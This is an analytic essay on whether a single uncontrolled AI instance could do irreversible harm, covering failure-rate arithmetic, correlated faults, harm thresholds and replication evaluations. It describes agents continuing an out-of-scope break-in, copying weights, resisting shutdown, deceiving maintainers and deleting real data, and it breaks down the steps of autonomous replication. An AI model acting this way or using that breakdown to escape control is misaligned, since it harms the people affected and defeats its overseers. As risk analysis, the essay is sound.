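# What a single uncontrolled AI instance would need to do irreversible harm

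## What one AI instance is, and why the number matters

In discussions of AI risk, loss of control means that an AI system has gone outside its authorised limits and its human operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it in roughly this way. People usually discuss the risk for AI as a whole, as if a company's model or a whole generation of models might escape human control together. A narrower question is whether one running copy, with no allies when it starts, could do irreparable damage. Answering it requires knowing what counts as one running copy, which is less obvious than it sounds.

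### Weights, harness, agent, instance

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and then mostly leaves unchanged. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

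A model on its own only produces text. To get work out of it, developers put it in a harness, which is software that gives the model a task and tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps its notes and runs a loop. On each turn of the loop, the model receives the record so far and writes the next step. If that step is a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record. A model in a harness is an agent. According to The Indian Express, an agent differs from ordinary chat in practice because it can take a series of actions with little human intervention, so its errors can have effects beyond a single conversation.

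An instance is one agent at work, with its own context (the record it is working from) and its own memory. It is not the same thing as a machine, since a single conversation can move between chips in several parts of the world, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*. Two instances can run from identical weights, and a difference in context alone is enough for one to debug a website while the other plans a holiday.

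Only computing power limits how many instances run at once. In the simple case described in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer who doubles the computing power for running a model can run twice as many copies and get twice the output, with no further training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in autumn 2025 that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. The same calculation, which the report calls speculative, put OpenAI's hardware at the equivalent of 7 million human workers on the tasks that AI could then do, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. That figure measures labour, and the number of instances would probably be higher because each separate conversation is one. If a conversation averages ten messages, which is a guess, 4 billion messages a day would mean 400 million instances a day.

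Who can start an instance depends on who can get the weights. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series, publish the weights, and anyone may copy them and run the model on their own machines. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. The harness of an uncontrolled agent built on a closed model may run anywhere, but each step of the agent's reasoning still takes place on the developer's chips or those of a cloud partner, and the developer can refuse the next request. The agent normally cannot access its own weights. When Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether agents could set up copies on other machines, the Qwen agents copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT agents had to copy Qwen's weights because they could not transfer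 their own.

### Would it try, could it succeed, does it have the chance

Arguments about dangerous AI often combine three separate questions. Propensity is how likely an instance is to attempt something. Capability is whether the attempt would work. Opportunity is whether the instance's surroundings allow it, including which tools it has, which networks it can reach, and who is watching. Air and colleagues explicitly distinguish propensity from capability and say that they measured only capability. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, adds the role of opportunity: the underlying model sets the tendency to misbehave, and the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it cannot itself move money or delete a server.

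Much of the published evidence concerns propensity. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven warning signs of loss of control, and most of them (scheming, deception, actions to avoid shutdown) are things a system attempts. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server when it learns it will be replaced, the attempt shows a propensity but doesn't show whether the copy would have run.

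The distinction also helps in interpreting the incidents of 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had been sceptical about models escaping human control, discussed the incidents in an essay that The Indian Express summarised. They conceded that companies had been worse at basic controls than they had expected, which concerns opportunity, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments, which concerns capability. They conceded less about propensity, arguing that the agents were still pursuing assigned tasks, that humans could still intervene, and that there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

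The question of what a single uncontrolled instance would need in order to do irreversible harm is mainly about capability. Propensity also matters when estimating how likely such an instance is to arise.

### The chance of at least one

Suppose that each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of resisting control, and that a million instances run independently of one another. Nobody has measured such a rate; the number is only there to show how the arithmetic works. A given instance behaves with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. All million behave with that probability multiplied by itself a million times, so the chance that at least one resists is

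1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

A failure rate that sounds negligible for one instance can make it more likely than not that at least one instance in the fleet will fail. With ten million instances at the same rate, that probability is above 99.99%.

How alarming this is depends on how many resisting instances a catastrophe takes, which in turn depends on what one instance can do. If one is enough, the low average rate gives little protection, and bringing the risk for a million instances down to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a hundred million. If it takes ten at the same time, the original rate is already very good, because the chance of ten or more resisting is about one in nine million.

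*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general calculation. If pᵢ is the probability that the i-th use of a model produces some bad behaviour, the aggregate risk over n uses is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This reduces to the calculation above when every pᵢ is the same. In practice the probabilities differ widely, and the few most dangerous uses often account for much of the risk. A fleet average of one in a million could mean that every instance is slightly risky, or that a handful in very unusual situations are quite likely to fail.

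Testing does not easily settle which. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion uses would trigger it about a hundred times. Jones and colleagues try to address this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure and extrapolating from the highest scores. They used 900 samples to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and for dangerous-information requests their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. That is a respectable result, but it depends on the test containing the right kinds of prompt. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, it under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models they tried. Those models were small and the failure was mild (a reply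 that opens with an offensive word). But Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation, that deployment can contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, would apply to more serious failures too.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, concludes that near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough, and adds that an agent able to replicate could turn a single failure into many. The calculation alone does not support this conclusion, because it counts attempts whether or not they could succeed. If only one resisting instance in a thousand had both the ability and the opportunity to do serious harm, the 63% would fall to about 0.1%. This is somewhat reassuring, but perhaps not for long, since an improvement in the weights raises the ability of every instance at once.

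### Copies that fail together

The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats instances as independent. A million instances of one model share the same weights, so a fault in one may be present in all of them.

Suppose, for example, that one training run in a hundred leaves a hidden fault, and that each instance of a faulty model has a one-in-10,000 chance of resisting. Instances of the other ninety-nine models never resist. The average failure rate is still one in a million. But a developer who runs a million instances of one of these models now has a 99% chance that none will resist and a 1% chance that about 100 will.

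| Resisting instances needed for catastrophe | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if the weights may carry a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 1% |

Correlation makes it less likely that any instance goes wrong, but much more likely that many go wrong together if one does (about a hundred in this example). Independent faults are therefore the greater worry if one instance is enough to do irreversible harm, while a shared fault is the greater worry if it takes many. The reassuring figure in the bottom row depends entirely on the assumption that instances fail independently.

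In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had groups of identical agents bet on the answers to factual questions. The errors of any two agents had a correlation ρ of 0.70. Under the paper's formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents hardly helped. The measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 from five agents to forty, and the formula levels off at 1/ρ as N grows. Part of the cause appears to be the training step that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, that step alone raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

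Buying models from several companies reduces correlated errors less than one might hope. In the same experiments, the errors of agents from different model families still had a correlation of 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some of that correlation arises because every model's error depends on the same outcome. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how independent a mixed system is.

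Begin and colleagues tested small models on question answering and gave every agent in a group the same questions, so the 0.70 should not be read as a roughly seven-in-ten chance that any other instance will resist once one has. A million deployed instances mostly face different tasks. They share the same weights but usually not the same context, and whether an instance resists presumably depends on both. More plausibly, instances on unrelated jobs resist more or less separately, at a rate that depends on the model and that nobody knows in advance. The first clear case of resistance should then raise one's estimate of how likely every other instance of that model is to resist.

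The contexts of different instances sometimes overlap, and the instances then quickly stop acting independently. A developer may give hundreds of instances the same impossible task, or the instances may read each other's messages. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, one OpenAI agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway. It gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it", which Großmann quotes from an investigation by the research organisation METR.

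Shared weights also weaken the defence when one AI is used to check another, as companies increasingly do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model will tend to miss the same flaws when inspecting software as when writing it. When Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A monitor with the same weights as the agent it watches is more similar to that agent than any two programmers are to each other.

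### Three cases that strain the count

Arbel and colleagues open with an imagined household assistant in 2030. Its owner agrees to let it speed up the home internet, and it starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether this is one agent or eighteen. Larger swarms already exist. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 says the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Arbel and colleagues would look for a coherent set of goals and draw the boundary around whatever shares it. That is sensible in principle, but they admit that goals are hard to observe from outside. For estimating risk, it helps to count in two ways. Each of the eighteen contexts is a separate chance for something to go wrong, so the calculation above should count eighteen. But if the first instance has already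 gone wrong and is directing the others, what they do counts as the work of one instance. A rule that excluded sub-agents would be of little use for real systems, which routinely start them.

A second difficulty is that an instance may stop and later resume from saved memory, perhaps in a new harness or on newer weights. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the model and harness as replaceable, and defines an agent's continuity by its stored record and the authority to continue it. Under this definition, even if two copies have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, only the authorised successor counts as the continuation. A company could track its own agents this way, but the test is useless for an uncontrolled instance, which has no such authority. It seems better to count what is running. An instance that someone stops and restores once is still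 one instance, and its operators have not got rid of it by ending the process. If two copies are restored, they count as two instances as soon as their contexts diverge.

The weights alone would not bring the same instance back either. Arbel and colleagues doubt that a stolen copy of the weights would amount to the "escape" of any particular agent, since that agent may consist partly of its memory and context. The number of copies may also affect what a model is inclined to do. They cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the machine held their only copy.

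Two instances can also share a notebook. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, shows that a stored file can carry changes from one conversation to the next, even though each of the 32 conversations in a run starts with no memory of earlier dialogue. A series of conversations that take turns in this way behaves much like a single agent with a diary. Two instances that write in the notebook at the same time no longer fail independently, because a bad entry by one reaches the other. But neither started the other, and a harm that needed both is not the work of one. It is harder to classify a case where one instance leaves a note for no particular reader and another later finds it and acts on it. The writer did not knowingly help, so on a strict reading the second instance acted alone, even if it would never have done the harm without the note.

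## What makes harm irreversible, and what counts as acting alone

The words "single" and "irreversible" in the question still need definitions. An instance could do a great deal of damage that people later repair, or it could do lasting damage with so much help that it makes little sense to call it the work of one instance.

Irreversible harm here means severe damage that nobody can repair at any feasible cost within a human lifetime, or a process that people can no longer stop before it causes such damage. The damage has to be severe because small losses, such as a burnt letter, are often permanent too. The limit is a lifetime because people might repair almost anything short of extinction given enough centuries, but that would be too late for those who live through the damage. "Feasible cost" is the vaguest part of the definition. A country could replace every computer it owns to get rid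 of a hidden program, but whether it would do so depends on what the program was doing.

### Severity and persistence

In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) graded loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system from doing more harm and the harm it has already set going. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate a cost. From these they derived three grades.

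| Grade | Criteria | Example | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain, cost below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until people pull the systems offline | 8 |
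| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, impossible to contain | Human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US government, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They say none of their boundaries is exact.

Stix and colleagues scored both severity and persistence from one estimate of economic cost, on a logarithmic scale where $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. Every scenario therefore gets the same score for both. They defend this on the ground that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more, though they accept that the two properties are not always equivalent. This weakness matters here because an escaped agent hiding on other people's machines may be very persistent while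 having cost almost nothing, and the scale would give it a low score for persistence.

Persistence in their sense also differs from irreversibility. They compare the harm to a row of falling dominoes. Interrupting it means stopping the cascade, which is separate from standing the fallen pieces back up. A fire that burns out within an hour has low persistence, but it may have destroyed something irreplaceable. The question of how long a harm lasts is therefore better split in two: whether anyone can stop it, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

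Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern whether humans can stop a system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues point out that the wiped database could count under a literal reading of the European wording but not under the report's. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel chose a definition close to the European one in September 2026. None of these definitions requires irreparable damage. Operators could lose control of an agent for an afternoon with no lasting effect, or keep the ability to switch it off but fail to use it in time to prevent lasting harm.

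### Outcomes and processes

Extinction, mass death and a permanent loss of human control over the future are irreversible outcomes. Philosophers use the narrower term "existential catastrophe", which Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), applies to the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse of civilisation or a lasting tyranny from which people never recover. A pandemic that killed 500 million people would be irreversible harm, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom and Ord use the narrower category because they give great weight to the generations who might otherwise live. The wider category of irreversible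 harm is more useful for judging what one instance could do.

An irreversible process is harder to recognise than an irreversible outcome. Suppose an instance has copied itself to many machines, and the copies set up new ones faster than defenders can find them but have not yet hurt anyone. This population would count as irreversible harm if no feasible effort could remove it and if, left alone, it would go on to cause severe damage. The second condition is needed because copies that only earned enough money to pay for their own servers might be impossible to remove and still be only a nuisance. Calling them irreversible harm requires a reason to think they will eventually do something much worse.

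Time decides whether people can still stop a process. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, breaks a response into detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the intervention and confirming that it worked. Confirmation can come afterwards, so the condition for preventing the damage is roughly

time to detect + time to decide + time to deliver < time until severe damage.

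If detecting and stopping a process takes longer than the process needs to do its damage, the harm is irreversible in practice, even if an off switch exists. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is quick if a process needs weeks to do damage, but much too slow if it needs seconds. Detection can take far longer than the rest of the response. In the Hugging Face case, according to the Hindustan Times, the agents compromised the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. Those six days would have mattered a great deal if the agents had been setting up copies elsewhere. A process may become unstoppable without anyone noticing, and investigators may only be able to work out afterwards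 when it happened.

### Why irreversibility has a price of its own

Economists have a reason to treat irreversible losses differently from large ones. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody can restore it afterwards and better information will arrive later. They showed that development is then worth less than its expected benefits, even to someone who does not mind risk. Economists call the difference option value, the value of still being able to choose after learning more.

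A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. An operator can connect an agent to the open internet now or after a month of tests. Connecting it is worth 10 if the agent behaves and costs 50 if it escapes, and the chance of escape is one in ten. Connecting it now is worth, on average,

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

If the tests would reveal whether the agent is safe, and the delay reduces the payoff by 1, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, because the operator never connects an unsafe agent. If the operator could instead undo an escape, and doing so reduced the payoff by 5, connecting at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, slightly more than waiting. The chance of escape is the same in both cases, and only the ability to undo it has changed. The example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes tests that are never wrong, and real tests can easily miss a rare failure.

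Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts the argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) but warns against applying it too broadly. Nearly every choice closes off some possible future, so irreversibility alone cannot justify a precaution. Precautions can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die because a regulator delayed a medicine that would have saved them. In a later paper, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he separates the loss of an option from the loss of something with no real substitute. This distinction is a problem for any scale that measures harm in dollars, because a cost estimate assumes that enough money could make good the loss, and after the worst outcomes there may be nobody left to compensate.

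### The figures in law and company policy

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The threshold of 50 people was negotiated, and a California State Assembly bill analysis shows that an earlier version set it at more than 100.

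OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts thresholds close to California's for legal purposes, while its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets much higher ones for the company's own decisions.

| Document | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
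| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |

The last row may change because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company was still applying the framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September. California requires a yearly review of some definitions in SB 53, starting by January 2027, but that review covers which models and developers the law applies to and does not include the harm figures.

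All of these figures measure severity. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of property would cross California's line even if the owners replaced everything within a year. The self-sustaining population of copies would not cross it until somebody was hurt or a large amount of property was lost. A developer might still have to treat such a population as a foreseeable risk, but the duty to report incidents is narrower. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require an injury, a death or some other harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts under its own heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

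The *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to addressing irreversibility in a separate test. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track most closely is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could remedy it. A sudden harm therefore meets this criterion even if people can repair it completely.

If "severe" meant more than 50 deaths, a single large air crash would count as irreversible harm, because death is permanent. "Irreversible" would then add almost nothing to "severe". OpenAI's higher threshold, thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, is a better minimum for judging what one instance could do.

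### Acting alone

An instance acts alone if it causes harm without the knowing help of any human, or of any AI system that it did not start itself. A helper who knows the work will hurt people is an accomplice, even if they believe the client is an ordinary human criminal. A helper who thinks the job is harmless is not an accomplice, even if they know the client is an AI system.

An instance still acts alone if it pays a contractor to collect a parcel or set up a server and gives a false reason, because the contractor does not know what the work is for. Otherwise, anyone who delivered a parcel for it would count as an accomplice. One agent in the British evaluation came close to getting this kind of help. According to Eurasia Review, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused the code. If he had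 been fooled into approving it, he would not have been an accomplice, but his refusal shows that unwitting helpers can still obstruct an instance. If a contractor works out the purpose and carries on, the instance is no longer acting alone.

An instance that persuades someone to release a pathogen is not acting alone if that person understands what it is, however skilful the persuasion. The same is true if the instance blackmails someone into knowingly helping. Persuasion is an ability too, and an instance that could reliably recruit people would be at least as dangerous as one that needed nobody. But the distinction is about what the instance lacks. An accomplice may supply hands, a laboratory, money or a legal identity, and counting this as acting alone would hide whether the instance could provide these itself.

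The actions of copies and sub-agents count as those of the instance that started them, even if they run on another company's weights. An agent that was already running is a separate party. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't count as an instance acting alone, because OpenAI had started the agents and they were communicating with each other.

An instance may also set off systems that others built, such as trading software that sells automatically when prices fall. Nobody knowingly helps it, so the instance acts alone, even if it contributed only one false message. The same holds if it tricks another company's AI agent into treating a harmful step as routine. The rule gives a stranger result when the instance sets off people rather than software. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that escalates a military conflict until two sides bomb each other. The pilots know they are dropping bombs,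 but they do not know they are helping the AI system, and each side believes it is responding to the other. It seems right to say that the instance acted alone here, but most of the destructive power was already in place, so how much one instance can do depends partly on what already exists for it to trigger.

SB 53's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" concerns whether people were watching or directing the model. A model could fit that description and still not be acting alone, because an accomplice can help it without watching or directing it.

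The unilateralist's curse differs from the problem of a lone AI system, although people sometimes describe such a system in those terms. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The most mistaken member decides for everyone, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members should give more weight to the group's judgement. An uncontrolled AI instance, however, may know that an action is harmful and take it because it serves its goal, in which case advice to defer to the group would achieve nothing. Both problems arise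 only where one actor can bring about the result without the others.

### Five harms on the two scales

The table splits persistence into the two questions about stopping and repairing.

| Harm | Severity | Can people stop it? | Can people repair it? | Irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen database | Usually low | Yes | Partly | No |
| Week-long regional blackout | Moderate | Yes | Mostly | No |
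| Leaked weights | None at first | No | No damage yet | Only if severe damage must follow |
| Engineered pandemic | Very high | Eventually | No | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Disputed | No | No | Yes, if one counts it as severe |

Anthropic has disclosed a real case of the first kind. The Hindustan Times reported that during an evaluation, Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 reached an actual business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A company with good backups can restore deleted records, but it cannot make private information secret again once the data has spread. The loss may therefore be permanent, though it is usually far too small to count.

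A blackout can cost much more and still do less permanent damage. If each day without power cost $20 per person, which is a guess and probably too low, a week-long blackout affecting ten million people would cost $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues stop calling an event a deviation at that level of loss. Some people would probably die, which is irreversible, but power would return and most of the economic damage could be repaired.

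Once many people have copies of a model's leaked weights, nobody can recall them, but nobody has been hurt yet. Developers of open-weight models release weights on purpose, so the loss of secrecy cannot itself be the harm. The harm depends on what the model can do, whether others will use it for that, and whether defenders have time to prepare.

The graded account and the definition of irreversible harm differ most clearly on engineered pandemics. Stix and colleagues place both of their pandemic scenarios in the bounded grade because people could eventually contain the outbreak, but an outbreak that killed millions would still be irreversible harm.

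Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide their own future and never get it back. Stix and colleagues left it out as too uncertain for their method. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Disempowerment could happen without any deaths or damage, leaving people healthy and well fed but unable to change anything important. How severe that is depends on how much one values self-government. Calling it permanent is a prediction, and even someone living ten years into it could not be sure it was true.

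## How the threshold is defined and tested

Evaluators test whether an AI instance has the abilities it would need to do irreversible harm, because they cannot let it attempt the harm itself. They set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a given harm becomes possible or at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed.

Defining a testable threshold means naming the harm, listing the steps that lead to it, and setting a task for each step with a rule for what counts as success. The wording needs as much care as the tasks. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) address the fear that AI will start improving itself too fast for anyone to respond. They set the threshold at the point where AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. "Rapidly" means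 within a year or so. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human help" means a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Each of these figures is easier to dispute than the claim that AI might "run away". Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools and do not mean them to trigger action automatically.

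Of the abilities with a long record of testing, autonomous replication is the most relevant to a lone uncontrolled instance. An agent replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. This could produce a population of copies that people can't stop, and an instance with many copies can do more than it could alone.

### Twelve tasks in 2023

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, published a pilot test of this ability in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities of an AI agent: making money, turning money or other resources into computing power, installing its own weights and harness on new machines and improving them, and noticing when a plan has failed and trying another.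 They deliberately left out escaping from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still apply if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights.

They then chose twelve tasks that they thought a system with all four abilities would mostly be able to do.

| Kind of task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Finding information | Find a password in a file system; list the BBC's ten most-read stories; look up an Austrian election figure; identify two new employees of a company and their email addresses |
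| Using outside services | Create a Bitcoin wallet; make a phone call through an online service; get a consenting student's university password with a deceptive email |
| Running AI systems | Set up an open-weight model on a rented server; write a new agent; make the agent restart automatically; retrain a model to handle longer texts |
| Finding a suitable tool | Count the dogs in a picture |

Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, attempted each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Human overseers checked actions that would affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the result. When a model refused by writing that it could not complete a task, an overseer changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and the run continued. In one run of the password task this happened ten times, on about 6% of the agent's actions. The pilot therefore tested capability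 and provides little evidence about propensity.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the harder ones, they often wrote a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. In the password run, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the student, built an unconvincing login page, and then repeatedly clicked the wrong part of a website. A Claude agent, asked to make sure that its harness always restarted, guessed the harness's location wrongly and ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been running on that machine.

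Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, and that casual users of the same models were very unlikely to get close without retraining them. They were much less confident about future models. The tests gave no good assurance about a generation trained with 100 times the effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models partway through training. This warning was sensible, because an agent that fails by misreading a web page may need only modest improvements to succeed.

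### RepliBench and the meaning of pass@10

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, is a larger and more systematic suite. It has 20 task families and 86 tasks, although the institute's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65. The tasks cover four domains and, unlike those in the 2023 pilot, include obtaining the weights.

| Domain | Example | Results in April 2025 |
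|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account using simulated email and text messages | Strong on cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at an identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights past security measures of varying strength | Difficulty with the more realistic defences |
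| Replicating onto computing power | Set up a copy that can itself set up another copy | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak; difficulty setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch |

The institute tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and above 50% on 9 of the 20 when the institute counted only the hardest variants. Both scores use a measure called pass@10, which is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and attempts are independent,

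pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

A pass@10 of 50% needs a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt, and a model that succeeds one time in five has a pass@10 of 89%. A score "above 50%" on a family could therefore come from a model that succeeds on nearly every attempt or one that fails on most of them. The measure makes sense if an instance can fail nine times, learn nothing from it, and try again without consequences. It overstates what an instance could do if its first mistake would lead someone to check the logs.

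The institute reported a different measure, the average success rate, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%. As in April, models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

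These results are over a year old, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. The results are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a model can do at the end of 2026.

### What a failed step proves, and what a passed one doesn't

Each RepliBench task is a component test, which covers one step of a longer job. An end-to-end test requires the agent to complete the whole job in one run. The distinction matters because passing a component test and failing one support conclusions of different strength.

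If replication requires a step that a model cannot do, even after serious attempts to get the best out of it, then the model cannot replicate, however good it is at everything else. The AI Security Institute claims, more cautiously, that a model unable to perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate, given the institute's account of what replication requires. The institute used a form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out which combinations of smaller events would lead to a failure.

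The main weakness of this method is that some steps may not be necessary. Every model failed the identity check, but an instance that obtained computing power without a bank account would not face one. If there were three independent ways to get resources and an instance had a 30% chance with each, it would have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of succeeding with at least one, so failing at one would be weak evidence that it couldn't get them. Stealing weights is even more clearly unnecessary for an agent running on an open-weight model, because the weights are already public.

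Success on every component does not show that the chain works, and the institute says so. Take six steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

An agent that looks competent at every stage would fail to complete the whole chain about three times in four. With ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 95%, provided that no failure leads defenders to notice the agent and shut it down. The next table assumes that defenders notice each failed attempt with a fixed probability, and that the agent gets no more attempts after that.

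| Chance that defenders notice a failed attempt | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 26% |

Even imperfect detection helps a great deal. But the agent may not have to start over after a failure. If it can try each step twice without being noticed, it completes the chain 78% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the agent fails by chance. But a model may fail at a step because it lacks the ability to do it, and then retrying won't help. An average can hide this. Five steps with a 96% success rate and one with a rate of zero also average 80%, but the agent would never complete that chain. The institute's 60% figure is also an average, and scores were lower in the later stages, so raising 0.6 to some power would not give the probability of replication. Only an end-to-end test can show how the steps fit together, and the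 later experiments in which agents copied themselves across machines come closer to that.

### Errors in both directions

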